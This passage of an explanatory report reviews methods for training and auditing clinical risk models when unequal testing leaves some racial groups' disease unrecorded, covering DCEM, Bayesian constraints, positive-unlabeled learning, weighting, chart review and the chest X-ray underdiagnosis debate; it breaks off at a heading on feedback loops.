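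Untested patients in an undertested group therefore keep more of their estimated risk than similar patients in the other group. Chang and Wiens intend this to offset the advantage of frequently tested patients, whose disease is more often recorded in the labels.

The model trains on all patients at once, so tested patients also affect the estimate. Tested patients who are sick count double, because both terms of the loss fall as their estimate rises. As a result, DCEM's outputs are not accurate probabilities. The table shows what each method would predict for many patients with identical features and a true risk of 30%, if DCEM runs until its estimate settles.

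| | Clinicians test 80% | Clinicians test 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Untested-as-negative rule | 24% | 6% |
| Training only on tested patients | 30% | 30% |
| DCEM | 44% | 40% |

DCEM removes most of the difference that unequal testing creates, but the risks it predicts are too high. Chang and Wiens designed it to rank patients, so a hospital that acts when predicted risk exceeds 5% would first have to recalibrate the scores using labels it trusts.

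Training only on tested patients gives the right answer in this example because there are plenty of tests and no unrecorded facts. DCEM is more likely to help when tests are scarce for some kinds of patients.

### Testing DCEM on simulated gaps

Chang and Wiens compared the methods on simulated patients, using 20,000 each for training, validation and evaluation. A quarter of the patients were sick, and a quarter were tested. Clinicians tested the sicker group less often. They tested 17% of the group in which 33% were sick, and 33% of the group in which 17% were sick. Chang and Wiens repeated the comparison with 12 relationships between features and disease.

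They measured ranking by AUC and fairness by the ROC gap. A ROC curve plots the share of sick patients a model detects against the share of healthy patients it wrongly flags, at every cutoff. The ROC gap is the area between two groups' curves, so a gap of zero means equal performance at every cutoff.

DCEM's median AUC was 0.787, compared with 0.657 for treating untested patients as negative and 0.815 for training only on tested patients. Its median ROC gap was 0.030, the smallest of any method. The next smallest, 0.034, came from a method with an AUC of only 0.677.

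The model trained only on tested patients did better than DCEM in the typical case but was much less consistent. Its AUC fell to 0.623 in the worst of the 12 versions, while DCEM's never fell below 0.768. This consistency is DCEM's main advantage, because developers do not know in advance which version resembles their hospital.

Chang and Wiens also tested weighting in the same setting. Its median AUC of 0.829 was higher than DCEM's, but its worst result was 0.598 and its median ROC gap was 0.048. A doubly robust method, which combines weighting with a model of disease, did badly, with a median AUC of 0.643 and a ROC gap of 0.117. Chang and Wiens suggest that adjusting the extreme testing probabilities may have biased it.

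To see which parts of DCEM matter, they removed them one at a time.

| | Median AUC | Median ROC gap |
|---|---|---|
| Fill in missing labels once | 0.676 | 0.063 |
| Repeat, without the second term of the loss | 0.767 | 0.056 |
| Full method | 0.791 | 0.031 |

Repetition accounts for most of the improvement in ranking, and the second term for most of the improvement in fairness. (The full method's results differ slightly from those above because they come from a separate run.)

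DCEM did best when clinicians undertested the group with more disease and there were at least half as many tests as sick patients. It did worse than other methods when there were less than a third as many tests as sick patients. Training only on tested patients worked about as well as DCEM when there were at least three times as many tests as sick patients. When clinicians tested the sicker group more often, DCEM had a smaller ROC gap than treating untested patients as negative, but no clear advantage over the other methods. These cutoffs come from simulations in which a quarter of patients were sick, and they may not apply to rarer diseases.

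### The sepsis experiment

Chang and Wiens then used real intensive care records of 5,301 Black and White patients from MIMIC-III, an earlier version of the Boston dataset. About 90% had a blood culture, so the researchers treated the recorded sepsis diagnoses as the truth. They hid some of the labels using artificial rules that selected one racial group for testing 1.5 times as often as the other. The rules used patients' breathing rate and blood pressure, weighted in 11 different ways.

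When there were four times as many tests as sepsis cases, DCEM had a median AUC of 0.620, compared with 0.593 for the next-best method. An "oracle" model, trained on all the labels before any were hidden, reached only 0.633, so DCEM achieved most of the accuracy possible on a difficult task. It did less well on the ROC gap, at 0.105. Three other methods had smaller gaps, although one of them ranked patients worse than chance.

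This experiment shows that DCEM can work with real patients' features, but the testing bias was simulated. Both measurements used in the testing rules were also inputs to the model, so the simulated testing decisions never depended on information that the model lacked, whereas doctors in a real emergency department often act on such information. DCEM takes its initial estimates from a model trained on tested patients, so it is vulnerable to the same error as that model. The experiment was also small, with about 1,060 patients in the test set, so a difference of 0.027 in AUC could be due to chance.

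Real testing gaps would challenge a method more, but nobody knows what the missing tests would have found. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026) studies how to evaluate models using actual differences in laboratory ordering between intensive care units. Without the missing results, the researchers could not calculate their method's error in that experiment.

### Modeling what the doctor saw

Balachandar and colleagues developed a Bayesian model that allows for unrecorded facts, such as how much pain a patient seemed to be in. It represents everything relevant that the doctor knew and the data lack as a single unknown number, u, for each patient. For a disease that is either present or absent, the equations are:

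u ~ Uniform(0, σ²)

r = x·β_Y + u

P(y = 1) = sigmoid(r)

P(t = 1) = sigmoid(αr + x·β_Δ)

The sigmoid function, 1 / (1 + e^−r), converts any number into a probability. The risk score, r, is the sum of the unrecorded facts and the recorded features, weighted by β_Y according to their effect on disease. A larger σ² means that unrecorded facts matter more.

The last equation describes the decision to test. The chance of a test rises with the patient's risk at a rate set by α. The weights in β_Δ capture everything else that affects testing, such as screening policies, access to care and bias. If race is one of the features, a negative weight for a racial group means that clinicians test patients in that group less often than other patients at the same risk.

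In an invented example, two equally common kinds of patients have identical records and differ only in u, with x·β_Y = −3, x·β_Δ = 2 and α = 1 for both.

| | u = 0 | u = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of disease | 4.7% | 26.9% |
| Chance of a test | 26.9% | 73.1% |

The disease rate is 20.9% among tested patients and 10.7% among untested patients, although their records are identical. A model trained only on tested patients would predict 20.9% for everyone, and weighting would not change this.

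If a developer knows from another source that 15.8% of all these patients have the disease, they can calculate the rate among untested patients, which they cannot calculate from test results alone. Clinicians test half of the patients, and 20.9% of those tested have the disease, so the rate among the untested half is 2 × 15.8% − 20.9% = 10.7%. Balachandar and colleagues call this kind of outside knowledge a prevalence constraint and implement it by penalizing estimates whose average risk differs from the known prevalence.

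The model also has an expertise constraint, which assumes doctors and patients mostly choose tests according to risk. For at least one feature, the developer sets the weight in β_Δ to zero, so the feature affects testing only by affecting risk. Height is one such feature for breast cancer. If taller women have more mammograms, the model then treats this as a sign that taller women are at higher risk.

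Without such constraints, the estimates depend heavily on the exact form of the equations. When the outcome is a continuous number, such as an oxygen level, one version of the model is equivalent to the Heckman correction, a 1970s method from economics for nonrandom samples. Economists usually add constraints to that method for the same reason.

Balachandar and colleagues show that fixing one parameter, c, cannot on average make another parameter, θ, less certain. The proof uses a standard identity:

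Var(θ) = E[Var(θ | c)] + Var(E[θ | c])

The last term is never negative, so knowing c cannot increase the uncertainty on average. This result assumes that the constraint is correct. A wrong prevalence could make the estimates more precise but less accurate. On simulated data that matched the model's assumptions, both constraints generally brought the estimates closer to the true values.

### The breast cancer study

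Balachandar and colleagues applied the model to 54,746 women in UK Biobank, a research database. The women were 45 or younger at the start of a ten-year period, and 51% had a mammogram during it. Of those tested, 3% were diagnosed with breast cancer. The model's seven features were genetic risk, earlier biopsies, age at first period, height, a measure of deprivation, race and age.

The researchers set the overall prevalence at 2%, based on national cancer statistics. With the figures above, this implies that about 1% of untested women had cancer, whereas only 0.05% had a recorded diagnosis. They applied the expertise constraint to biopsies, age at first period and height, but not to race or deprivation, because that would have assumed that there was no inequality in testing.

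The Bayesian model's AUC was 0.63 among tested women. For untested women, the researchers checked the predictions against diagnoses reported at later visits by those who returned, and the AUC was again 0.63. The untested-as-negative rule had an AUC of 0.60 in both groups. Among the untested women who returned, cancer was 2.5 times as common in the fifth with the highest predicted risk as in the lowest fifth (4.1% vs. 1.6%). The untested-as-negative rule produced the same ratio, so the Bayesian model's advantage for these women was small.

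The clearer benefit of the prevalence constraint was a plausible age trend, since estimated risk no longer rose and then fell with age. Estimated u also seemed to reflect real information missing from the model's inputs. The researchers had withheld family history of breast cancer, and 15.6% of women in the highest fifth of estimated u had such a history, compared with 7.5% in the lowest fifth.

The study's estimates suggest that Black and Asian women were less likely to have a mammogram than their risk warranted, but both confidence intervals included zero because the groups were small. The study therefore neither establishes nor rules out a racial gap in mammograms. It found stronger evidence that women at high genetic risk had fewer mammograms than the model predicted, perhaps because neither they nor their doctors knew about that risk.

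The results were similar when the researchers assumed that 50% more or 50% fewer of the untested women had cancer. But developers cannot tell from an overall prevalence how the missing cases divide between racial groups. To correct a racial testing gap, they would ideally have a separate prevalence for each group, measured independently of routine diagnosis. Antibody surveys can provide this for some infections, and autopsy studies for some cancers. A disease registry is less suitable because undertesting also keeps cases out of the registry.

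The model is also slow to fit. Quadrupling the number of features roughly tripled the running time, and Balachandar and colleagues say their current software probably could not handle a very large number of features.

### Positive-unlabeled learning

Some records list diagnoses but do not show who was examined. If a patient has no dementia code, a doctor may have ruled out dementia or may never have considered it. Positive-unlabeled learning treats diagnosed patients as sick and everyone else as unknown.

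The simplest version assumes that every sick patient has the same chance, c, of being diagnosed. A patient's risk is then:

P(y = 1 | x) = P(diagnosed | x) / c

Dividing every group's recorded rate by the same overall detection rate does not correct for unequal testing. In the earlier example of two equally large groups, 10% of each group were sick, but the records showed 6.0% in group 0 and 4.5% in group 1. Testing found 52.5% of all cases, and dividing by that figure gives 11.4% and 8.6%, which average to the correct 10% but still differ between the groups. Testing found 60% of the cases in group 0 and 45% in group 1, and dividing each group's recorded rate by its own figure gives 10% in both. The developer therefore needs an estimate of underdiagnosis for each group.

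When the records show who was tested, positive-unlabeled learning wastes information because it treats a patient with a negative test the same as one with no test. Chang and Wiens criticize one such method for this.

Tran, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Fair positive unlabeled learning for predicting undiagnosed Alzheimer’s disease*, used the approach on health records from the University of California, Los Angeles. They trained and tested their models on 97,403 patients aged 65 to 90, of whom 4,250 had an Alzheimer's diagnosis. Their method has four steps:

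1. Train a model to distinguish diagnosed patients from all others. Patients who score below every diagnosed patient, are at least 70 and have no related codes become reliable negatives.
2. Train a second model on the diagnosed patients and reliable negatives. Within each racial or ethnic group, label the highest-scoring unknown patients as positive until the group's total approaches its estimated prevalence in the population. Label some low-scoring patients as negative.
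3. Train the final model on all of these labels.
4. Choose a separate cutoff for each group, so that the share of patients classified as having the disease matches the share with a diagnosis or other signs of it.

The other signs, or proxies, were related diagnosis codes, such as memory loss, and medications. The researchers also used the proxies to evaluate the model because they had no definitive diagnoses for the remaining patients. The table compares the results with those of a model trained under the untested-as-negative rule. Sensitivity is the share of patients with a diagnosis or proxy whom the model identified.

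| | White | Black | Hispanic | East Asian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosed in the records | 4.3% | 5.8% | 4.3% | 3.9% |
| Estimated prevalence in the population | 10% | 18.6% | 14% | 7.4% |
| Classified as having Alzheimer's by the new model | 18.7% | 22% | 18.5% | 19.3% |
| Sensitivity, untested-as-negative rule | 0.45 | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.39 |
| Sensitivity, new model | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.77 | 0.77 |

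The first two rows suggest that the records contained 43% of expected cases among White patients but only 31% among Black and Hispanic patients. The new model was much more sensitive than the other model in every group, and its sensitivity varied little between groups. Its precision, the share of positive classifications that were correct according to the proxies, was between 0.77 and 0.80, compared with 0.77 to 0.88 for the other model.

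These results probably overstate how well the model finds undiagnosed Alzheimer's. Memory loss has many causes besides Alzheimer's, but it was the only proxy for 44.6% of the patients counted as undiagnosed cases. When the researchers stopped counting it as a proxy, precision fell to between 0.53 and 0.67. Memory loss and other dementia codes were also among the model's most important inputs, so the model partly identified patients by the same codes used to check its predictions. It classified 19.3% of East Asian patients as having Alzheimer's, more than 2.5 times the estimated prevalence in that group.

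Genetic risk scores gave mixed support for the model's classifications. Overall, patients whom the model classified as having Alzheimer's had higher scores than other patients, but among Black patients, those classified as having the disease had slightly lower scores. Tran and colleagues note that the scores came from studies of people of European ancestry and may not work well for other groups.

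The method may also miss the patients whom doctors have neglected most. If a doctor never asks a Black patient about her memory, her record contains neither a diagnosis nor a memory-loss code, so the model is unlikely to flag her. Matching each group's total to its population prevalence adds positive labels, but they go to patients whose symptoms someone recorded.

In *Clinically Informed Semi-Supervised Learning Improves Disease Annotation and Equity*, Moradi, Shah and colleagues (2025) apply semi-supervised learning, which combines labeled and unlabeled records, to glaucoma.

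### Choosing a method

None of these methods has clearly been shown to correct for real racial gaps in testing when checked against definitive diagnoses. Developers should therefore train models with at least two methods and compare the predictions for each group. If the undertested group's predicted risk differs a lot between models, the predictions depend on an assumption about untested patients, and the hospital may need to test or review a sample of those patients before it relies on any of the models.

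| Method | Suitable situation | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Untested-as-negative rule | Clinicians test nearly everyone who might be sick | Underestimates risk, most of all in groups whose cases clinicians miss |
| Training only on tested patients | Every kind of patient has many tests, and the data include almost everything clinicians considered | Extrapolates badly where tests are rare; misjudges untested patients if clinicians used unrecorded facts |
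| Weighting by testing probability | As above, but the model is simple and tested patients are an unusual mix | Becomes unstable when some testing probabilities are very low; does not correct for unrecorded facts |
| DCEM | Clinicians undertest the sicker group, tests are moderately common, and the model only has to rank patients | Ranks poorly when tests are very scarce; overstates risk; does not correct for unrecorded facts |
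| Bayesian model with constraints | Unrecorded facts matter, there are few features, and a reliable prevalence is available | Gives misleading results if the prevalence or the expertise constraint is wrong; slow with many features |
| Positive-unlabeled learning | Records show diagnoses but not who was examined, and each group's rate of underdiagnosis is roughly known | Shifts a group's predictions if its estimated rate is wrong; misses patients whose symptoms nobody recorded |

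## Checking a model when untested patients have no known diagnosis

Whichever training method developers choose, someone has to check the finished model for each racial and ethnic group. The usual audit compares the model's predictions with labels held back from training. Those labels generally come from the same hospital as the training data, where clinicians tested some groups too rarely, so a biased model can pass the audit.

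The two groups in the earlier example each have 10,000 patients, of whom 1,000 are sick. Testing found 600 of the sick patients in group 0 and 450 in group 1. Suppose a model flags 80% of the recorded cases in both groups but only 40% of the unrecorded ones, perhaps because it has learned to miss the same unusual symptoms as the doctors. It also flags 450 of the 9,000 healthy patients in each group.

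| | Group 0 | Group 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded cases flagged | 480 of 600 | 360 of 450 |
| Unrecorded cases flagged | 160 of 400 | 220 of 550 |
| Sensitivity according to the records | 80% | 80% |
| True sensitivity | 64% | 58% |
| Precision according to the records | 44% | 35% |
| True precision | 59% | 56% |

True sensitivity is an average over recorded and unrecorded cases, weighted by how common each is. For group 1, that is 0.45 × 80% + 0.55 × 40% = 58%. An auditor who relied on the records would see equal sensitivity and miss the gap of six percentage points.

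The auditor would also count sick patients as false alarms if the model flagged them but they had no recorded diagnosis. Group 1 has more of these patients, so the model's precision for that group looks nine points worse when it is actually about two points worse. A hospital that responded by raising the cutoff for group 1 would miss even more of that group's sick patients.

### How missing labels distort each measure

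An auditor can leave untested patients out of the evaluation instead of counting them as healthy. In *Avoiding Biased Clinical Machine Learning Model Performance Estimates*, Corbin, Baiocchi and Chen (2022) examined how this affects common performance measures. They simulated 10,000 patients and a model that predicted each patient's risk exactly. They then hid some of the labels in five ways and evaluated the model on the patients whose labels remained, using a cutoff of 50% risk.

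| Labels missing | Sensitivity | Precision | AUC | Calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.84 | Accurate |
| Half, at random | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.84 | Accurate |
| Mostly for easy patients (risk far from 50%) | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.68 | Accurate |
| Mostly for hard patients (risk near 50%) | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.91 | Accurate |
| For half of the sick patients | 0.75 | 0.61 | 0.84 | Risk seems overestimated |
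| For half of the healthy patients | 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.84 | Risk seems underestimated |

When missing labels depend on the patients' features, the patients with labels differ from the overall patient population. If most of them have a risk near 50%, the model has to rank patients whose risks barely differ, and its AUC falls. Calibration stays accurate because, at any given level of risk, patients with and without labels are equally likely to be sick.

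Whether a label is missing can also depend on the disease itself. If a random half of sick patients have no recorded diagnosis, the model's measured sensitivity does not change, because it is calculated only from sick patients. But at every level of predicted risk, the measured share of patients with the disease will be too low.

These distortions can create a racial gap where none exists. If clinicians tested a random half of one group but mostly the uncertain cases in another, an auditor could measure an AUC of 0.84 in the first group and 0.68 in the second, even if the model's risk estimates were exactly right for everyone. Selective testing could also hide a real gap. In a hospital, testing probably depends on both recorded features and unrecorded signs of disease, so an auditor cannot assume that any of these measures is reliable.

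Weighting patients by their chance of having a label, as developers do in training, can correct the estimates:

weighted measure = Σ(mᵢ / pᵢ) / Σ(1 / pᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the chance that patient i has a label, and mᵢ is the model's result for that patient, such as 1 for a correct prediction and 0 for a wrong one. Both sums include only patients with labels. AUC compares pairs of patients, so Corbin and colleagues calculated it from a weighted ROC curve instead.

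Weighting recovered the true values in all five simulations, but the researchers knew the probabilities of testing because they had set them. An auditor has to estimate these probabilities, and as in training, the estimates are reliable only if testing depended on recorded features alone.

### Withholding a random share of alerts

A model in use can also cause labels to go missing. Corbin and colleagues trained three models on Stanford hospital and clinic records to predict whether blood tests for hematocrit (the share of blood made up of red cells), troponin and sodium would be abnormal. The models were meant to reduce unnecessary testing by alerting doctors when a result was so predictable that they could skip the test.

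If doctors follow such alerts, the hospital loses the results that the model predicts best and keeps those it predicts less confidently. In a simulated deployment on orders from 2020, the AUC calculated from the remaining results was up to 20% below the true AUC. A monitoring team could conclude that the model had deteriorated and withdraw it, although it was working as intended.

The researchers address this by withholding a random share of the alerts. Suppose doctors place 1,000 orders, 600 of which would trigger an alert, and the software withholds 5% of those alerts. Doctors then perform about 30 tests they might otherwise have skipped. Each of these results counts 20 times, and each of the 400 orders that triggered no alert counts once, so together they represent all 1,000 orders.

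The auditor ignores results from doctors who saw an alert and tested anyway, because those doctors may have known something that isn't in the record. The chance that a patient gets a label then depends only on the model's prediction and a random number, so the auditor knows that chance exactly. The weighted AUC matched the true AUC at every alert threshold the researchers tried.

Withholding fewer alerts makes the estimate less precise, because each result represents more patients. The problem is worse for small groups. If 10% of the 600 alerts were for Black patients, only about three of their alerts would be withheld. The study did not compare racial groups.

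The method also cannot show how a model performs on patients whom no doctor thought of testing, since it recovers only the results of tests that doctors were about to order. To learn about those patients, a hospital would have to offer the test to a random sample of them. Withholding an alert is also riskier for some models than for others. Here it leads to an unnecessary blood test, but withholding a sepsis alert could delay treatment.

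### Later outcomes

Some missed illnesses become apparent later. An auditor can check whether untested patients whom the model rated as low risk later died, had a serious complication or returned to the hospital. Schubert and colleagues used this check and found that their heart models ranked untested patients in reverse order of risk. The check takes little work if the hospital already has the data.

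Death is the outcome least dependent on a clinician's judgment, but hospitals do not learn of every death. Corbin and colleagues point out that if a patient has no visits a year later, a hospital may need an outside source, such as Social Security death records, to learn whether the patient is alive. Also, most missed illnesses are not fatal, and many deaths are unrelated to the disease the model predicts.

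Readmission is more common but harder to interpret. Wang, Landers and colleagues (2022), in *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models*, warn that it measures how much care patients use, which depends on need but also on insurance, willingness to seek care and local hospitals' resources. They assessed four widely used 30-day readmission models and found no validation study that compared performance between Black and White patients.

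Suppose a model wrongly rates 100 sick White patients and 100 sick Black patients as low risk, and 60 of the White patients but 40 of the Black patients return to the hospital. An auditor who counted returns would wrongly conclude that the model missed fewer Black patients. Counting returns can also overstate how many Black and Hispanic patients a model missed, because these patients have higher readmission rates than average in the United States, and some of those readmissions may reflect poor care after discharge.

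### Reviewing a sample of charts

Clinicians can read the charts of a random sample of tested and untested patients and judge who was sick, but this is slow. According to *Reliable fairness auditing with semi-supervised inference* (Gao and Gronsbell, 2026), labeling one discharge summary can take up to ten minutes, and often several experienced clinicians have to agree on the label.

Detecting a modest gap between groups takes a large sample. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between 64% and 58% sensitivity in the example above, an auditor would need about 1,000 sick patients in each group. At a prevalence of 10%, that means reading about 10,000 charts per group, or more than 3,000 hours for a single reader. Oversampling patients who are likely to be sick and weighting the results would reduce the number of charts needed.

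Reviewers also cannot find illness that nobody documented, so a review can favor the model in the group whose illness clinicians most often overlook.

Software can help find suspicious labels. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (Parikh, Frank and colleagues, 2026) compares the outlines people drew on images with the confident predictions of models trained on other images, then measures whether disagreements are concentrated in one group. The researchers call these results proxy estimates because the model, rather than the label, may be wrong. The approach seems poorly suited to undertesting, since a model trained on records that miss some cases may learn to expect a negative label in those same cases.

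### Combining a few labels with many unlabeled records

Gao and Gronsbell developed a method called Infairness that needs fewer reviewed charts. It has three steps:

1. Clinicians determine the true diagnosis for a small random sample of patients.
2. Within each group, the auditor uses this sample to estimate how likely a patient is to be sick, given the model's score and other information such as age and insurance.
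3. The auditor applies these estimates to all the unlabeled patients and calculates the model's performance from them.

The auditor estimates sensitivity by dividing the expected number of sick patients among those the model flagged by the expected number among all patients. If 2,000 flagged patients have an average estimated risk of 30% and the other 8,000 have an average of 5%, the expected numbers of sick patients are 600 and 400. Estimated sensitivity is therefore 600 out of 1,000, or 60%.

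Even if the estimates in the second step are imperfect, the final result approaches the true value as the labeled sample grows, as long as the statistical model behind them includes both the score and whether it exceeded the cutoff. An earlier method that relied on a stricter assumption did worse when that assumption was false. In one simulation, its 95% confidence intervals contained the true gap only about 70% of the time with 400 labeled patients and less than 40% of the time with 1,000, because the larger sample narrowed the intervals around the wrong value.

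Gao and Gronsbell used Infairness to audit a model that identifies depression from intensive care discharge summaries. They had true labels for 872 patients and none for 28,766 others. They found no significant difference in sensitivity or false-positive rate between White and non-White patients. Compared with using the labeled patients alone, the method reduced the variance of the estimated gaps by at least 43.5%, which makes a confidence interval about a quarter narrower. This reduction is useful, but an auditor would still need several hundred labels.

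The auditor cannot use routine test results as the labeled sample, because the method requires randomly chosen patients and clinicians do not choose whom to test at random. If a patient's chance of being labeled depends on recorded information, the auditor also has to weight the sample. Very small groups remain a problem. In a simulation with about 40 labeled patients in the smaller group, the confidence intervals were less reliable than they should have been.

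### Data in which everyone was tested

Missing tests cannot distort an audit if every patient was tested. Some screening programs, such as the depression screening at Cedars-Sinai, and some clinical trials come close to testing everyone. *Fairness Evaluation of Risk Estimation Models for Lung Cancer Screening* (Gaur, Vitale and colleagues, 2025) used data from the US National Lung Screening Trial, which assigned 26,722 participants to three annual CT scans.

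The researchers evaluated three models on 5,911 scans from 3,492 participants. At 90% specificity, one model detected 69% of malignant scans from White participants (confidence interval 65% to 73%) and 39% of those from Black participants (23% to 59%). The clinical risk factors they could check did not explain the difference. An unequal chance of being scanned cannot explain it either, but confirming cancer after a suspicious scan takes further tests, which clinicians may not order equally often for both groups.

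Only 28 of the malignant scans came from Black participants, and the model detected about 11 of them. With so few scans, the size of the gap is very uncertain, even though the two confidence intervals do not overlap.

The participants also differ from ordinary patients. They were 55 to 74 years old and had smoked the equivalent of at least a pack a day for 30 years. Gaur and colleagues cite research showing that Black Americans and women are less likely to meet such a smoking requirement, although lung cancer risk is higher among Black men than among other men. Auditors cannot use the trial to measure how well a model works for the people its entry rules excluded. A new trial of this kind would be far too expensive for most hospitals, so auditors usually have to rely on existing ones.

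### Bounds on what the missing labels could hide

Even without more data, an auditor can calculate the best and worst results that the missing labels allow. Suppose that in the example at the start of this section, clinicians tested 2,000 patients in each group, and the model flagged 500 of the 8,000 untested patients. The table shows the possible range of the model's sensitivity.

| Assumption about untested patients | Group 0 | Group 1 |
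|---|---|---|
| None | 6% to 89% | 5% to 91% |
| 10% of each whole group is sick | 48% to 88% | 36% to 86% |
| In addition, the model flags sick untested patients at least as often as untested patients overall, but no more often than recorded cases | 51% to 80% | 39% to 80% |

Sensitivity is lowest if the model flagged none of the sick untested patients and highest if it flagged as many of them as possible. Without assumptions, the ranges of possible sensitivity are too wide to be useful. Knowing the true prevalence narrows them considerably, but even with both assumptions the groups' ranges overlap, so the auditor can't tell which group, if either, the model serves better.

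Bounds can be more informative for checking whether a better model exists. A similar question arises in US employment law when a hiring procedure disadvantages a protected group. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (Liu, Molinari and Velez, 2026) gives a way to check whether a model could be on the "fairness-accuracy frontier". A model is on this frontier if no alternative is at least as accurate for both groups and at least as fair, and better on at least one of these measures. If the data rule this out for every possible set of missing labels, the method constructs a single alternative that is more accurate for both groups and no less fair, whatever the missing labels are.

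For this result, Liu and colleagues measure accuracy by the share of wrong decisions and fairness by how similar the groups' selection rates are. The fairness measure requires no diagnoses, which makes the problem easier, but equal selection is a poor standard if one group is sicker. For other measures, they assume that tested and untested patients with the same features have the same risk. They have not yet applied the method to real data, and their software is still under development. They also cite Rambachan and colleagues (2025), who place bounds directly on performance measures under different assumptions about how people were selected.

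### The chest X-ray dispute

An audit of chest X-ray models led to a dispute about whether recorded labels can reveal bias at all. In *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021) trained models on three large public datasets and on a combined dataset of 707,626 images. The models predicted the label "no finding", meaning that the radiologist's report mentions no disease. The researchers defined the underdiagnosis rate as the share of patients with a recorded disease for whom the model predicted "no finding".

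Only one of the datasets, MIMIC-CXR from Boston, included race and insurance. In that dataset, the underdiagnosis rate was higher for Black and Hispanic patients, women, patients under 20 and patients with Medicaid. It was often even higher for patients in two of these groups. For example, the model missed disease more often in Hispanic women than in White women.

The model also made the opposite error, calling healthy patients sick, less often in these groups. The researchers argued that poor data quality would have increased both kinds of error, so they took the pattern as evidence of selective underdiagnosis. But the same pattern can arise whenever a model gives one group higher "no finding" scores overall and the same cutoff applies to everyone.

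Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker (2022), in *Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation of underdiagnosis*, replied that differences in age and disease prevalence between the groups in the data could explain the results. In the CheXpert dataset, for example, 21% of Black women under 40 had a "no finding" label, compared with 9% of those over 40. With a single cutoff, such differences would probably produce different error rates. Developers can correct for them by reweighting the data or adjusting the cutoffs. But if radiologists had overlooked more disease in some groups, relabeling the images might be the only reliable remedy.

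Their more fundamental objection was that the test images came from the same datasets as the training images and so would contain the same labeling errors. In the example of two groups of 10,000, a model that detected every sick patient would appear to raise 400 false alarms in group 0 and 550 in group 1, while a model that reproduced the flawed records exactly would appear perfect. An auditor could avoid this problem by assuming the test labels are correct, but then the training labels must be correct too, and the model cannot have learned its bias from them.

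This objection applies only to bias learned from wrong labels. A model can also perform badly for a group because its training data included few examples from that group, and an auditor with correct labels could detect that. In *Confounding factors need to be accounted for in assessing bias by machine learning algorithms*, Mukherjee, Shen and Liu (2022) made the related criticism that researchers should account for other differences between groups before attributing a gap to group membership.

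Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues acknowledged in the original paper that their labels might already contain clinicians' bias. They argued that this made the results more worrying, because a model could amplify the bias. Two of them later examined the labels with four other researchers in *Improving the Fairness of Chest X-ray Classifiers* (Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues, 2022). They had a radiologist read 1,200 reports that labeling software had marked "no finding". In earlier evaluations on MIMIC-CXR, the software's F1 score (a measure that combines precision and sensitivity) for this label was only 54.3%. The radiologist read the reports and not the images, so this check could not find disease missed by the radiologists who wrote them.

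Zhang and colleagues again found more underdiagnosis of Black patients than of White patients at a fixed cutoff, but no significant difference between the two groups in AUC or calibration error. They also found that training methods designed to equalize error rates did so only by making the model worse for every group. They recommended investigating how a gap arises before trying to remove it.

In *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models arise at the shared decision threshold*, Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026) evaluated 117 chest X-ray models for 13 findings at two hospitals. None showed a significant racial difference in AUC within either hospital. But false-positive rates differed significantly between racial groups in 107 models at one hospital, with a median gap of 12 false alarms per 100 X-rays without the finding, and in 54 models at the other, with a median gap of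 6. The same pattern appeared in 299 other models, including some trained on racially balanced data.

Age can affect underdiagnosis more than race does. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* (2025) reports that, for a model trained on images and text, underdiagnosis rates for women over 80 and women aged 18 to 40 differed by about 20 percentage points. An auditor who compares racial groups with different age profiles may therefore be measuring an effect of age.

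The later studies support Bernhardt and colleagues' view that much of the gap comes from using one cutoff for groups with different scores. Whatever its cause, the gap can still harm patients, because those wrongly classified as healthy may wait longer for care. Lotfinia and colleagues suggest examining the cutoff for each group before retraining a model. They also describe work by Lotter, who reduced a racial gap in underdiagnosis by using different cutoffs for different X-ray views, a method that does not require knowing a patient's race.

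Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues warned against setting cutoffs by group. Some combinations of race, sex and age contain too few patients to estimate a cutoff, and recorded race can be inconsistent. None of these studies can show whether radiologists overlook more disease in some groups, because most of the labels come from the radiologists' own reports. The datasets also contain only patients whom a clinician sent for an X-ray.

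### What a gap between groups means

Even with perfect labels, an accurate model can have different error rates in different groups. This can happen, for example, with a model that predicts every patient's exact risk and flags those at 20% or higher. Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) analyze why in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*.

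| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients at 5% risk | 5,000 | 8,000 |
| Patients at 20% risk | 5,000 | 2,000 |
| Sick patients | 1,250 | 800 |
| Sick patients flagged | 80% | 50% |
| Healthy patients flagged | 46% | 17% |
| AUC | 0.67 | 0.66 |

The model treats patients with the same risk the same way, yet it detects a far larger share of the disease in group A than in group B. This resembles the X-ray results, where AUCs were similar but error rates differed at a shared cutoff. To equalize sensitivity, a hospital would have to flag low-risk patients in group B or ignore high-risk patients in group A.

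Equal results do not prove that a model is fair either, as the earlier examples of equal AUC and equal recorded sensitivity show. Pfohl and colleagues also stress that fairness depends on what happens to patients when a hospital acts on the predictions, which no performance measure captures by itself.

They recommend stating how the groups are assumed to differ and then comparing similar patients. For the patients in the table, an auditor could give each of group B's high-risk patients a weight of 2.5 and each of its low-risk patients a weight of 0.625. Both groups would then have the same mix of risk, and the model's sensitivity would be 80% in each. If a gap remained after weighting, the same features might carry a different risk in each group, or the model might be using group membership in a way that worsens its predictions.

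Selective testing limits this approach. If doctors respond to unrecorded signs of disease and apply a stricter standard for testing to one group, a model could be well calibrated for both groups among tested patients but not among all patients.

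## Using a model without widening the testing gap

A hospital that uses a risk model to guide testing changes the records that the next version will learn from. If clinicians order fewer tests for patients with low scores, the hospital records less disease among them. When developers retrain the model on those records, it gives similar patients lower scores. If the first version underestimated one group's risk, each round of retraining can widen the testing gap between that group and others.

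### Two rounds of the feedback loop

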